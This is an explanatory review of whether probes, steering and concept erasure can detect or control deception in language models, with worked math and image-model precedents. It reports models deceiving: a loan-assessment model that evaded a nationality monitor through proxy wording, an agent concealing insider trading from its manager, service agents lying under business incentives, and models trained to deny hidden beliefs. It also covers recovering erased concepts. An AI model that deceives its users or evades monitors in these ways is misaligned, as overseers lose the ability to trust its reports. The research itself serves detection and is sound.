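# Whether concept-level interventions work for abstract behavioural concepts such as deception

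## What concept-level interventions are and why abstract targets may differ

A language model is a neural network that produces text a piece at a time, computing many intermediate numbers for each piece. Concept-level interventions work on those numbers. A researcher finds a pattern associated with a human concept, then reads, strengthens or removes it, usually without changing the prompt or the trained weights. The best-known demonstrations used targets that anybody can check, such as trees or a famous bridge. Safety researchers would like to use the same methods on flattery, deception and the pursuit of power. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists hidden intents such as deception among the things for which looking inside a model is most needed. It is not yet known whether a technique that works for bridges also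 works for deception, and there are reasons to expect difficulties.

Anyone can tell from the words whether a text mentions a bridge, but whether the speaker is deceiving also depends on what the speaker believes and is trying to achieve. Suppose a shop assistant tells a caller that the shop closes at five, when it closes at six. The assistant may have misremembered, guessed, or wanted to keep the caller away, and the sentence would be the same in each case. A true sentence can also deceive if it leaves out the part that matters. So anyone who collects examples of deception, or judges afterwards whether an intervention worked, has to know more than the words.

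### Activations and directions

Current language models are transformers: stacks of layers that process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The most important of these lists is the residual stream, a running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each token. In simplified form, as Barez and colleagues write it, the stream after a layer is

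new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

A researcher can add a vector to the residual stream just as the model's components add their outputs, and every later layer takes the result as input.

Just as two numbers specify a point on a page, the several thousand numbers in an activation specify a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Moving an activation along that direction should make the model's output express the concept more, and the activation's original position along it should show how strongly the concept is present. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats this hypothesis as the shared, often unstated, foundation of all the methods described below.

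*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all do. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) say the evidence strongly favours the weak form, citing a network trained on a board game that encoded the state of the board in a highly non-linear way. The weak form leaves open whether deception is one of the features that lie along a direction.

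### Reading, amplifying and removing

The most common way to find a concept direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. For example, if a model's activations had only two numbers, and their average was (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the concept direction *v* would be (2, 0). The second coordinate is zero because its average is the same in both groups.

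Reading a concept means fitting a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy model, the probe needs only the first coordinate and predicts that the concept is present when that coordinate exceeds 2, the halfway point.

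To amplify the concept, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates text. This is steering:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *h* is the original activation and α is the steering strength. With α at one half, the point (1, 1) moves to (2, 1), exactly on the probe's threshold. With α at 1 it lands on (3, 1), the average for examples that have the concept. Larger values push the activation past anything in the examples, and there the model's behaviour is harder to predict.

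Removal, or erasure, in its simplest form projects the direction out:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* / |*v*|²) *v*.

For (1, 1), the product *h*·*v* is 2 and |*v*|² is 4, so the formula subtracts half of *v* and leaves (0, 1). For (3, 1), it subtracts one and a half times *v*, which also leaves (0, 1). The two averages are now the same, so the probe can no longer separate them. Real activations are more complicated, and a single projection can leave traces that a newly trained probe will detect.

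Unlike the methods above, which start from labelled examples, a sparse autoencoder does not need them. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction and activation level, and someone has to work out afterwards what it represents.

In the toy example, the two sets of examples differ only in the concept. Suppose instead that the second coordinate tracks formality and the examples with the concept are more formal, so that their average is (3, 2). The difference of means is then (2, 1), and steering with it also makes the text more formal. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in real models, where a direction estimated from limited data can pick up other factors that occur alongside the concept, even when the concept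 does lie along a direction. Researchers can collect texts with varied subjects and styles that share little except a bridge, but it is much harder to collect deceptive texts that share nothing except deception.

Still, the method does work on at least one abstract behaviour, refusal, which is the tendency to turn down a request. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who took the average activation on prompts that a model refused and subtracted the average on prompts that it answered. They could strongly raise or lower refusal with the resulting direction. The survey cautions that other structures in the model may also carry refusal, and that finding one that works does not show that it is the only one. The same caution applies to every direction found this way.

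### Four tests of whether an intervention works

"It works" can mean several things, and studies of abstract concepts often establish only one of them. Four tests keep them apart:

1. The concept can be read on new data, including data unlike the examples used to fit the probe.
2. Adding the direction induces the behaviour.
3. Removing the direction suppresses the behaviour.
4. Other behaviour stays intact, a property known as specificity.

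Studies usually report the first test as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a probe gives three deceptive answers scores of 3.4, 2.6 and 1.8, and three honest answers scores of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.7, the deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC measures only ranking, and with a threshold of 2 this probe would still miss one deceptive answer and flag one honest one.

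A probe may achieve a good AUROC by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. To test for the second problem, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does, a check Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Neither high accuracy nor this check shows that the model uses the information. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, in which case steering or erasing along the probe's direction may have no effect.

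The second and third tests are about cause, and they can disagree. A strong enough push may produce a behaviour by some route that the model does not normally take, so success at inducing deception is no guarantee that ordinary deception runs through the same direction. Conversely, a behaviour may survive removal because the model holds the same information in more than one place. (The survey's word for the property behind the third test is necessity. Its "sufficiency" is stricter than the second test: it asks whether the behaviour persists when the experimenter overwrites everything except the chosen part.)

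Steering would automatically be specific if all concept directions were at right angles to one another. In the toy model, if politeness lies along (0, 1), adding (2, 0) to an activation leaves its politeness reading unchanged. If politeness lies along (1, 1) instead, the same addition raises the reading by 2. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) traces the hope of steering without side effects to a similar assumption, that concepts which do not logically interfere correspond to perpendicular directions under a suitable measure of angle. But a space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and models may well encode many more features than that, an idea known as superposition. If they do, some of those directions must overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls orthogonality "rarely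 perfect" in practice, but notes that a partial fit is often enough for steering.

So specificity has to be measured separately. Barez and colleagues propose dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an intervention shifts the target by 0.4 and each of two controls by 0.1, its specificity is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The usefulness of this score depends on the choice of controls, which is difficult for abstract targets. Recipes and arithmetic are obvious controls for a direction that represents a bridge. The most important control for sycophancy is agreement with users who are right, which looks almost the same as sycophancy.

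### Three senses of "abstract"

Calling deception abstract and a bridge concrete runs together at least three differences, and each would cause a different kind of difficulty.

One way a concept can be abstract is that the senses can't perceive it. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate words for concreteness; in *Specificity ratings for English data*, "banana" is an example of a high-scoring word and "belief" of a low-scoring one. There is some evidence that language models represent this distinction too, though it isn't obvious that it should matter to a network trained on text, which has perceived neither bananas nor beliefs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a direction inside a language model with animals at one end and concepts such as frustration, probability and causality at the other. Steering along it moved answers towards sensory detail or towards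 philosophical framing. This shows that the model represents the distinction, but not whether concepts at the abstract end are harder to steer.

Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, notes that "abstract" can mean the opposite of "concrete", as with beauty and a necklace, or broad rather than specific, as with animal and fish, or justice and restorative justice. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared concreteness and specificity across 13,518 English nouns, taking concreteness from human ratings and specificity from each word's position in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to particular. The correlation was about 0.26 to 0.36, depending on the measure, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. A concept can therefore be broad and concrete, like furniture, or narrow and abstract, like monotheism.

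Few words are both narrow and abstract, though. Only ten of the nouns fell above the midpoint for specificity and below it for concreteness, partly because the specificity measure used for that count rated most nouns as general. An experimenter who lists abstract concepts will probably choose broad ones, and if steering does badly on them, breadth may be the reason. A difference of means for a broad concept averages over many different things, and the average may fit none of them well.

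The remaining sense concerns what makes something an instance of the concept. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* (Richland and Zhao, 2026) contrasts categories such as "apple" and "chair", which people recognise by shape, colour or function, with relational categories such as "neighbor" and "barrier", which depend on how one thing relates to another. Instances of a relational category need not share any visible feature. A neighbour can be a person or a country, and a "hunter", in an example from *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery*, can be a lion, a human or a start-up company, as long as it is pursuing something.

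Deception is relational in this way because it depends on how a speaker's belief, statement and goal relate to each other. This is probably the most serious of the three difficulties. Choosing a narrower target, such as lies about one's own identity, can reduce breadth, but whether a statement is a lie still depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

### Sycophancy, deception and power seeking

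This research often studies sycophancy, deception and power seeking. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) cites early work that measured it as a model's endorsement of beliefs the user has stated. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief through false statements, misleading statements or omissions, although researchers disagree about how much intent the word requires. Power seeking is acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what a task requires.

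There is no settled view of what kind of thing terms such as "truthfulness" and "power seeking" refer to. Bartoszcze and colleagues class truthfulness as a concept, by which they mean a static property of the model, but they class power seeking as a function, alongside writing correct Python and answering in Spanish. A static property might be visible in a single activation, but power seeking may only become visible over a series of actions that each look unremarkable.

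The examples a researcher uses to compute a difference of means determine what the resulting direction represents. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several traits at once, builds its deception direction from a pair of instructions. One tells the model to deceive by misleading, leaving out key facts or giving false answers, and the other tells it to be completely honest. This is a reasonable working definition of deception, but the two sets of activations also differ in whether the model was told to deceive, and a model that deceives on its own would have had no such instruction.

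The directions from *ORBIT* still make some sense. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Deception and dishonesty scored 0.76. Honesty and dishonesty scored about −0.52, well short of −1, so in this model subtracting the honesty direction is not the same as adding the dishonesty direction, even though the two words are opposites.

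*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more general account of such mismatches. According to its subtitle, researchers are not probing or steering concepts at all. The paper proposes that activations carry information about the distribution of answers the model might give, and that steering changes this distribution. A direction labelled "deception" then predicts or produces deception only to the extent that the label matches a division among the model's possible answers. The match may be close for bridges, since answers about bridges share a vocabulary, but it may be weaker for deception, since a deceptive answer and an honest one can use exactly the same words.

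## What the methods achieved on concrete and visual concepts

Between 2017 and 2024, four demonstrations, three on images and one on a language model, showed that researchers could read, remove and amplify concrete concepts inside a neural network. Each also had failures, and it would be unreasonable to hold methods for deception to a standard that methods for concrete concepts such as churches and chairs did not meet.

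### Reading a concept: stripes and zebras

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether an image classifier relies on a concept that a person has in mind, such as stripes when it labels a photo "zebra". For stripes, they collected photos of striped things and a set of random photos, ran both through the classifier, and trained a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. It serves the same purpose as a difference of means.

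They then measured how the zebra score responds to a tiny step in that direction:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

where *a* is the activation for one photo, *h* is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, and *v* is the concept direction. The gradient ∇*h* gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of *a*. If *S* is positive, a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The final result, called the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of zebra photos for which *S* is positive.

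Even a set of photos with nothing in common yields a direction. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photos, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" had scored highly for zebras but failed this test. Wherever the directions passed the test, "striped" was the most important concept.

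They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions onto photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. A network could classify by the picture or by the caption, and its accuracy on photos without captions showed which it had used. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Every network relied more on the picture for cabs, while reliance on the picture for cucumbers grew as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people tried to judge which the networks had used from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

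This method does not change the model's output, so it cannot show that a concept can be induced or removed. An early result also hinted at problems with less concrete concepts. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties in photographs.

### Removing a concept: trees, churches and painting styles

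In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) removed objects from the output of a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Each layer of the generator has several hundred units, and each unit produces a coarse map of where it is active in the picture. The researchers compared these maps with the labels from a segmentation network, a separate model that assigns every pixel to an object class. They measured agreement as the area where the unit is active and the object is present, divided by the area where either is true. One unit scored 0.34 for tables, across different colours, materials and viewpoints.

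A unit can track tables without causing the network to draw them, so Bau and colleagues also searched for sets of units with the largest causal effect, forced them to zero and counted the object pixels that disappeared. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, and different sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. In bedrooms, windows were also hard to remove. The researchers suggest that objects are hard to remove when the network has learned that a scene always contains them.

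The follow-up study *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested the best-known example, trees, by switching off the 20 most tree-specific units. This removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images. The pictures still looked realistic, and the generator filled in the walls and windows behind the missing trees. The intervention had good specificity, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

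Whether an object could be added depended on context. When Bau and colleagues switched on units for doors, doors of a matching size and style appeared on buildings, but never in the sky or on a tree. Later layers can evidently cancel an intervention that doesn't fit its surroundings, so a failed intervention does not prove that the researcher picked the wrong units.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, worked on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts which part of the picture is noise, so that it can take some away. The researchers retrained a copy of the model towards a new prediction for prompts that name the unwanted concept:

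new prediction = *p*₀ − η(*p*꜀ − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, *p*꜀ is its prediction when the prompt names the concept, and η sets the strength. The bracket isolates what the concept contributes, and the formula pushes the other way. Unlike steering, this changes the model's weights permanently, but it rests on the same subtraction of "without" from "with".

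To test the method on objects, they made ten models, each missing one class, and generated 500 images of every class with each model. A standard image classifier then labelled the images, and the table gives the percentage it labelled correctly.

| Erased class | That class, before | That class, after | Other nine classes, before | Other nine classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
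| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 76.1 | 65.6 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

Erasing French horns removed them almost completely but badly damaged everything else. Erasing churches mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings. A higher strength setting (η) removes more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. In a test on nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83% to 92%, but also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. *CRCE* (2025) attributes part of the weakness to the method's design, which targets one concept without accounting for related or unrelated ones.

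Painting styles have no standard classifier, so thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, and erasure lowered this to 1.12. But the artists' genuine works averaged only 3.85, and works by similar artists averaged 3.16. The erasure clearly worked, though the raters were much less certain what counted as the style than people would be about an object such as a golf ball.

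### Whether broad notions are harder to remove than objects

According to *VisualErase* (2026), researchers later tried to make erasure more efficient, remove many concepts at once, and make the erasure harder to undo. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the methods succeed on narrow concepts such as Pikachu but still do worse on broad ones such as violence. In their examples, existing methods suppress bloodshed but leave gunfights and riots.

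They attribute this to broad concepts having several distinct forms, which a single direction cannot cover. They generate matched images with and without the concept, take the differences between the images' internal representations, and cluster those differences. They use the centre of each cluster as a prototype and steer image generation away from the prototype closest to the prompt. They used 16 prototypes for each harmful concept, two for a cartoon character and one for a painting style. For sexual and shocking content, removal improved as the number of prototypes rose from one to 16.

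The evidence that broad concepts are harder to remove is weaker than it looks, because Cai and colleagues score broad and narrow targets on different measures. Their results for the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues still allow a rough comparison. On prompts about violence, that method cut the share of images that a detector flagged as inappropriate from 40.1% to 6.3%, about 16% of the original rate. The average score for the ten object classes fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, which is also about 16% of the original. Across all seven harmful categories, about a third of the original rate remained, and the rate for illegal activity fell only from 19.4% to 16.7%. But the method also had little effect on churches, one of the object classes. Results vary more within each kind of target than between the two kinds.

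Illegal activity is an exception because legality depends more on rules and permission than on appearance. Even so, another method brought its rate down to 3.4%. Across all categories, the detector flagged 5.7% of the images made with that method, which does not use prototypes, and 5.2% of those made with Cai and colleagues' method. Explicitly covering a concept's separate forms may therefore not be essential. *Concept Corrector* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison by erasing birds, couches, two painting styles, nudity and "shock" in one experiment. Its method beat its rivals on everything except shock. This suggests that shock may be harder to erase, but a method can lose to a rival even on a concept that is easy for both.

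Erased content can also be recovered. Cai and colleagues report three sets of deliberate attempts, which succeeded 51% to 79% of the time against the 2023 method and 7% to 15% of the time against their own. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that guide the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept. Ordinary prompts may not reveal which has happened.

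### Amplifying a concept: the Golden Gate Bridge and its successors

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) provided the language-model demonstration in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check that label, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 texts that activated the feature, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that activated it strongly matched well, while those that activated it more weakly included some about other landmarks and bridges. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

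When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement from the same week, reports that the model's replies begin to focus on the bridge as the feature's strength increases.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature is misnamed because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the match weakens at low activations, and reply in effect that the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour. That is a fair defence of steering, but weak activations could still cause false alarms if a feature is used as a detector. The team also found features related to deception, sycophancy and power seeking, but chose the bridge for this check because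 its meaning was straightforward.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) later applied the approach to CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and captions in a shared space. The study scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it most are to one another. People who compared pairs of image sets agreed with the score's ranking 79.0% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart.

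The researchers then attached the autoencoder to LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP's output to answer questions about pictures. When they turned up a pencil feature, the love poem they had asked for shifted towards pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. When they turned down a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives in a photo as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries beside them.

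The researchers also tested 1,000 features without picking the best ones. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and prompted it to name the contents in one word, then measured how well the word matched the images that normally activate the feature. Random pairings scored 0.185 and correct ones 0.283. Steering raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259, or from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way between those two scores. The study leaves the relation between specialised and broad concepts to future work, so it does not show whether the same would hold for a concept like violence.

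### What made these results easy to check

Three conditions helped in nearly all of this work. In most realistic settings deception lacks all three.

| Condition | Concrete concepts | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that do not come from the model under study | A segmentation network marks the tree pixels | Researchers usually have to build the label into the experiment, for example by telling a model to lie |
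| An outcome visible in one output | A single picture shows whether the church is gone | A single answer may be plainly false, but the belief and goal behind it are not visible |
| Clear negative examples | Most random photos contain no stripes | Mistakes, fiction and tact resemble deception, and random text differs from deceptive text in many other ways |

Even for objects, outside labels cover only what the labeller can recognise. One unit in Bau and colleagues' study responded consistently to white bars at the top and bottom of a picture, but the segmentation network had no label for them. The problem is worse for more abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues had previously checked simple features, such as one for Arabic script, by calculating how likely tokens in that script were, relative to all other tokens, when the feature was active. This method does not extend to abstract features,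 which have no fixed set of tokens. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, and they expect this to be harder for more abstract features.

Another feature from the same study, which responds to errors in computer code, suggests that abstraction alone does not block validation. It fired when the variable "right" was mistyped as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. Turning it up made the model produce an error message for correct code, and turning it down on faulty code made the model give the output that the corrected program would have produced. These are a few selected examples, and the researchers suspect that other features represent other kinds of error. But the concept is relational in the same way as deception, since "rihgt" is wrong only because nothing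 in the program has that name. Running the program can show whether it contains an error, whereas no comparable test shows whether a false answer was a lie.

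## Arguments about whether deception is a single thing inside a model

Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the speaker believed and wanted, but researchers looking inside a model find activations, directions and features. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that interpretability researchers have paid too little attention to how descriptions of beliefs and wants relate to descriptions of these internal components. If deception does not correspond to any single part of the model's computation, a direction labelled "deception" may represent something else.

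### Intentions and computations

Angelou and Smith use the term "intentional level" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. People routinely do this with language models, for instance when they say that a model is confused because it thinks they are using a different software package. At the algorithmic level, researchers describe step by step how the system produces its behaviour. Concept directions belong to the algorithmic level, but strategic deception, which means misleading someone to serve a goal, belongs to the intentional level because the deceiver has to act on a belief about what someone else will believe.

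The most convenient case is what Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence, where one internal variable tracks one intentional state. Their example is refusal, which a single direction reliably triggers. Deception might instead consist of several simpler capacities, such as modelling the user and pursuing a long-term goal, each with its own representation. The network might also hold several overlapping representations of deception, or it might have no separate representation of it at all. Similarly, a chess program that searches ahead can be said to know that one move is better than another, but no single part holds this knowledge, because it comes out of the whole search. Angelou and Smith compare looking for a deception variable to a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is.

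Angelou and Smith do not show that any of these possibilities is true of deception. A commenter on their post suggested that a model's belief that Paris is the capital of France probably does have a simple correspondence, so a detector could catch every intentional lie by comparing what the model believes with what it writes, without any account of strategy. Smith doubted that this would extend from static facts to judgements such as "this safeguard is adequate". A model could also tell users what they want to hear without registering whether it is true, which is misleading but not quite lying. The discussion ended with concessions that deception might have a simple correspondence after all, and that researchers may not need to settle the general question before they train a probe. But they do need to decide which of their examples are lies, which again requires a judgement about what the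 model believes.

### Why the labels are hard to trust

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception.

An agent's beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so anyone who knows two of the three can make a good guess at the third. A biologist can assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from its actions. A language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. In plain conversation, the model also produces only words, so researchers have no other actions to compare them with. If it contradicts itself, they can't easily tell which statement reflects its belief.

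Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. An opossum can play dead without any belief about what the predator thinks, but a poker player who bluffs needs a belief about what the opponent thinks. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play is harder to classify. It may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

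Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned this or had just picked up a habit of criticising some applicants.

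Language models also role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether a secure facility has been breached. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and gaze. MASK would score this as dishonest, although the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

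A language model may not be able to be "only acting" in the way a person can. A human actor has a self to return to, whereas a model has learned to imitate many writers, and its helpful assistant may be just the most likely of its characters. The safety question is whether the model would stop playing a deceptive character if the stakes were real, and stopping when asked doesn't show that it would.

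Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often record a model's answer in a neutral setting, apply pressure, and count a contradictory answer as a lie, which assumes that the belief has stayed the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and dropped the claim only when given strong evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the claim as soon as it was asked to stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was honest.

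Even a well-designed test for deception can produce ambiguous results. Each prompt in an early version of one data set contained a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. If a model knows the right letter and gives a wrong one, that looks like a clear lie. But Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. It was probably looking for a way to refuse within the required format, though it may also have tried to deceive the user and been too inept to hide it.

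### Attempts to get better labels

One alternative is to drop intent and ask only whether a model states something it believes to be false. This is more tractable because, for many factual claims, researchers can test a belief by asking about it in different ways and checking whether it influences other answers. A reliable detector of known falsehoods would be valuable even if nobody could describe the model's goals. Role-play, changed beliefs and the choice of test cases still cause problems. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, notes that the lies were often factual claims that a judge could check without understanding goals or intent. Lies about how to weigh evidence would be harder to check, particularly for a judge weaker than the model.

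Researchers can also take their labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A written plan to mislead leaves little doubt that the model intended to deceive. But this method labels deceptive answers as honest when the model didn't write out its plan, and a probe trained on these labels may learn to detect talk about deception rather than deception itself. The method also becomes less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

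In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build models whose beliefs they could verify. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours that the models acknowledge in their reasoning but deny in their answers. One type believes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but says it has no information when asked whether it believes the user is male or female. This partly makes up for the missing actions, since the model acts on one belief and asserts another. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, the versions built on two successive base models behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of cases.

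Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing lie detectors is circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some existing method can catch, even though a new detector would be most useful for the lies those methods miss.

Another option is to let deception arise without an instruction to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives service agents only a business incentive to deceive. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied in most of the eight service domains, while other models lied widely, and the domains where lies were concentrated differed between models. Obedience to an instruction to lie cannot explain these lies, but a learned habit of protecting the business could.

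Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but point out that nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) reviewed their own labels and changed about a quarter of them. They suspect that human categories of lying may not match what models represent.

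### From a deceptive output to a deceptive mechanism

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips two fair coins. One decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. The coins are independent, so on average a quarter of the outputs are "I will trade, I will not admit it." These outputs look deceptive, but nothing in the system chooses concealment because it misleads anybody. Biased coins don't change this. If the first lands on "will" and the second on "will not" 90% of the time each, 81% of the outputs look deceptive, but the system would refuse to admit trading just as often if it had not traded.

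If a language model contained such a process, a researcher could still get a direction by labelling its outputs and taking a difference of means, just as a random set of photos yields one. Shkolnikov describes four errors that lead from a deceptive-looking output to an unsupported claim about its cause, and tests for each in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Deferred commitment is the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. In a guessing game, the prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been holding a different secret in each run. When a later question asked for the choice, the answers ranged across the ten options, so the instruction to choose had not made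 the model settle on one. Answers also changed when the question was repeated within one game, which earlier researchers had interpreted as drifting beliefs. When the prompt itself stated a secret choice, that choice received about 99.9% of the probability and the drift almost disappeared, which showed that the models could keep a secret they had been given.

Selection misattribution is the error of assuming that the answer a model gave was the one it assigned the highest probability. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and software then usually picks one partly at random. Shkolnikov showed models a log of equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling settings often excluded the less likely answer. When a false answer remained possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had assigned the true answer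 a higher probability.

Utility misattribution is the error of calling a preference for a false answer deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to it. To test this, Shkolnikov adapted a well-known scenario in which the model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager called Amy asks whether Alpha knew beforehand. The measure is the model's preference for concealment before any sampling takes place:

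*q* = *P*(conceal) / (*P*(conceal) + *P*(admit)).

If the model gives the concealing answer a probability of 0.3 and the truthful one 0.1, *q* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows nothing about the source of the trade, and in the other she has already received the tip-off message. When no money was at stake in either version, Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

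This is the most important positive finding in the study. It resembles the test with the sceptical dog owner, and a blanket habit of denial would not produce it. But the size of the effect depends heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points when "yes" meant admitting the tip, and only 8 points and 1 point when "yes" meant concealing it. A follow-up on whether the model's estimate of Amy's beliefs explains the effect was inconclusive. In an exploratory comparison, telling Alpha to maximise returns also increased concealment slightly when concealment would *lose* the gains, so the models were not simply pursuing the goal in the prompt.

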